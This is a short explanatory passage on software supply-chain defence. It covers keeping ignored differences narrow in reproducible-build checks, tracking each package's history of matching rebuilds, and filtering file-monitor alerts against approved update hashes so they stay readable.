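A team can reduce false alarms when comparing builds by ignoring differences known to be harmless. But an attacker could hide a change in anything the team ignores, so the exceptions need to be narrow. For example, a team can reasonably ignore the date field in an archive, but if it ignored every difference in a compiled program, it would have no reason to rebuild the program.

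It's also more useful to track each package's record of matching its rebuilds than to treat every mismatch alike. If the date package has matched for 20 releases and suddenly doesn't, someone should stop the update and find the cause. A mismatch in a package that has never matched is weak evidence of tampering, so the company needs another check for that package until the maintainers fix their build.

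File monitors lose their value in the same way. An ordinary update can change thousands of installed files, and if the monitor reports each one, people will learn to approve the whole list. The company can avoid this by having the monitor report only changed files whose hashes don't match an approved update. The remaining alarms would be few enough to read, and would include changes such as a build script that differs on a day when nobody edited it.
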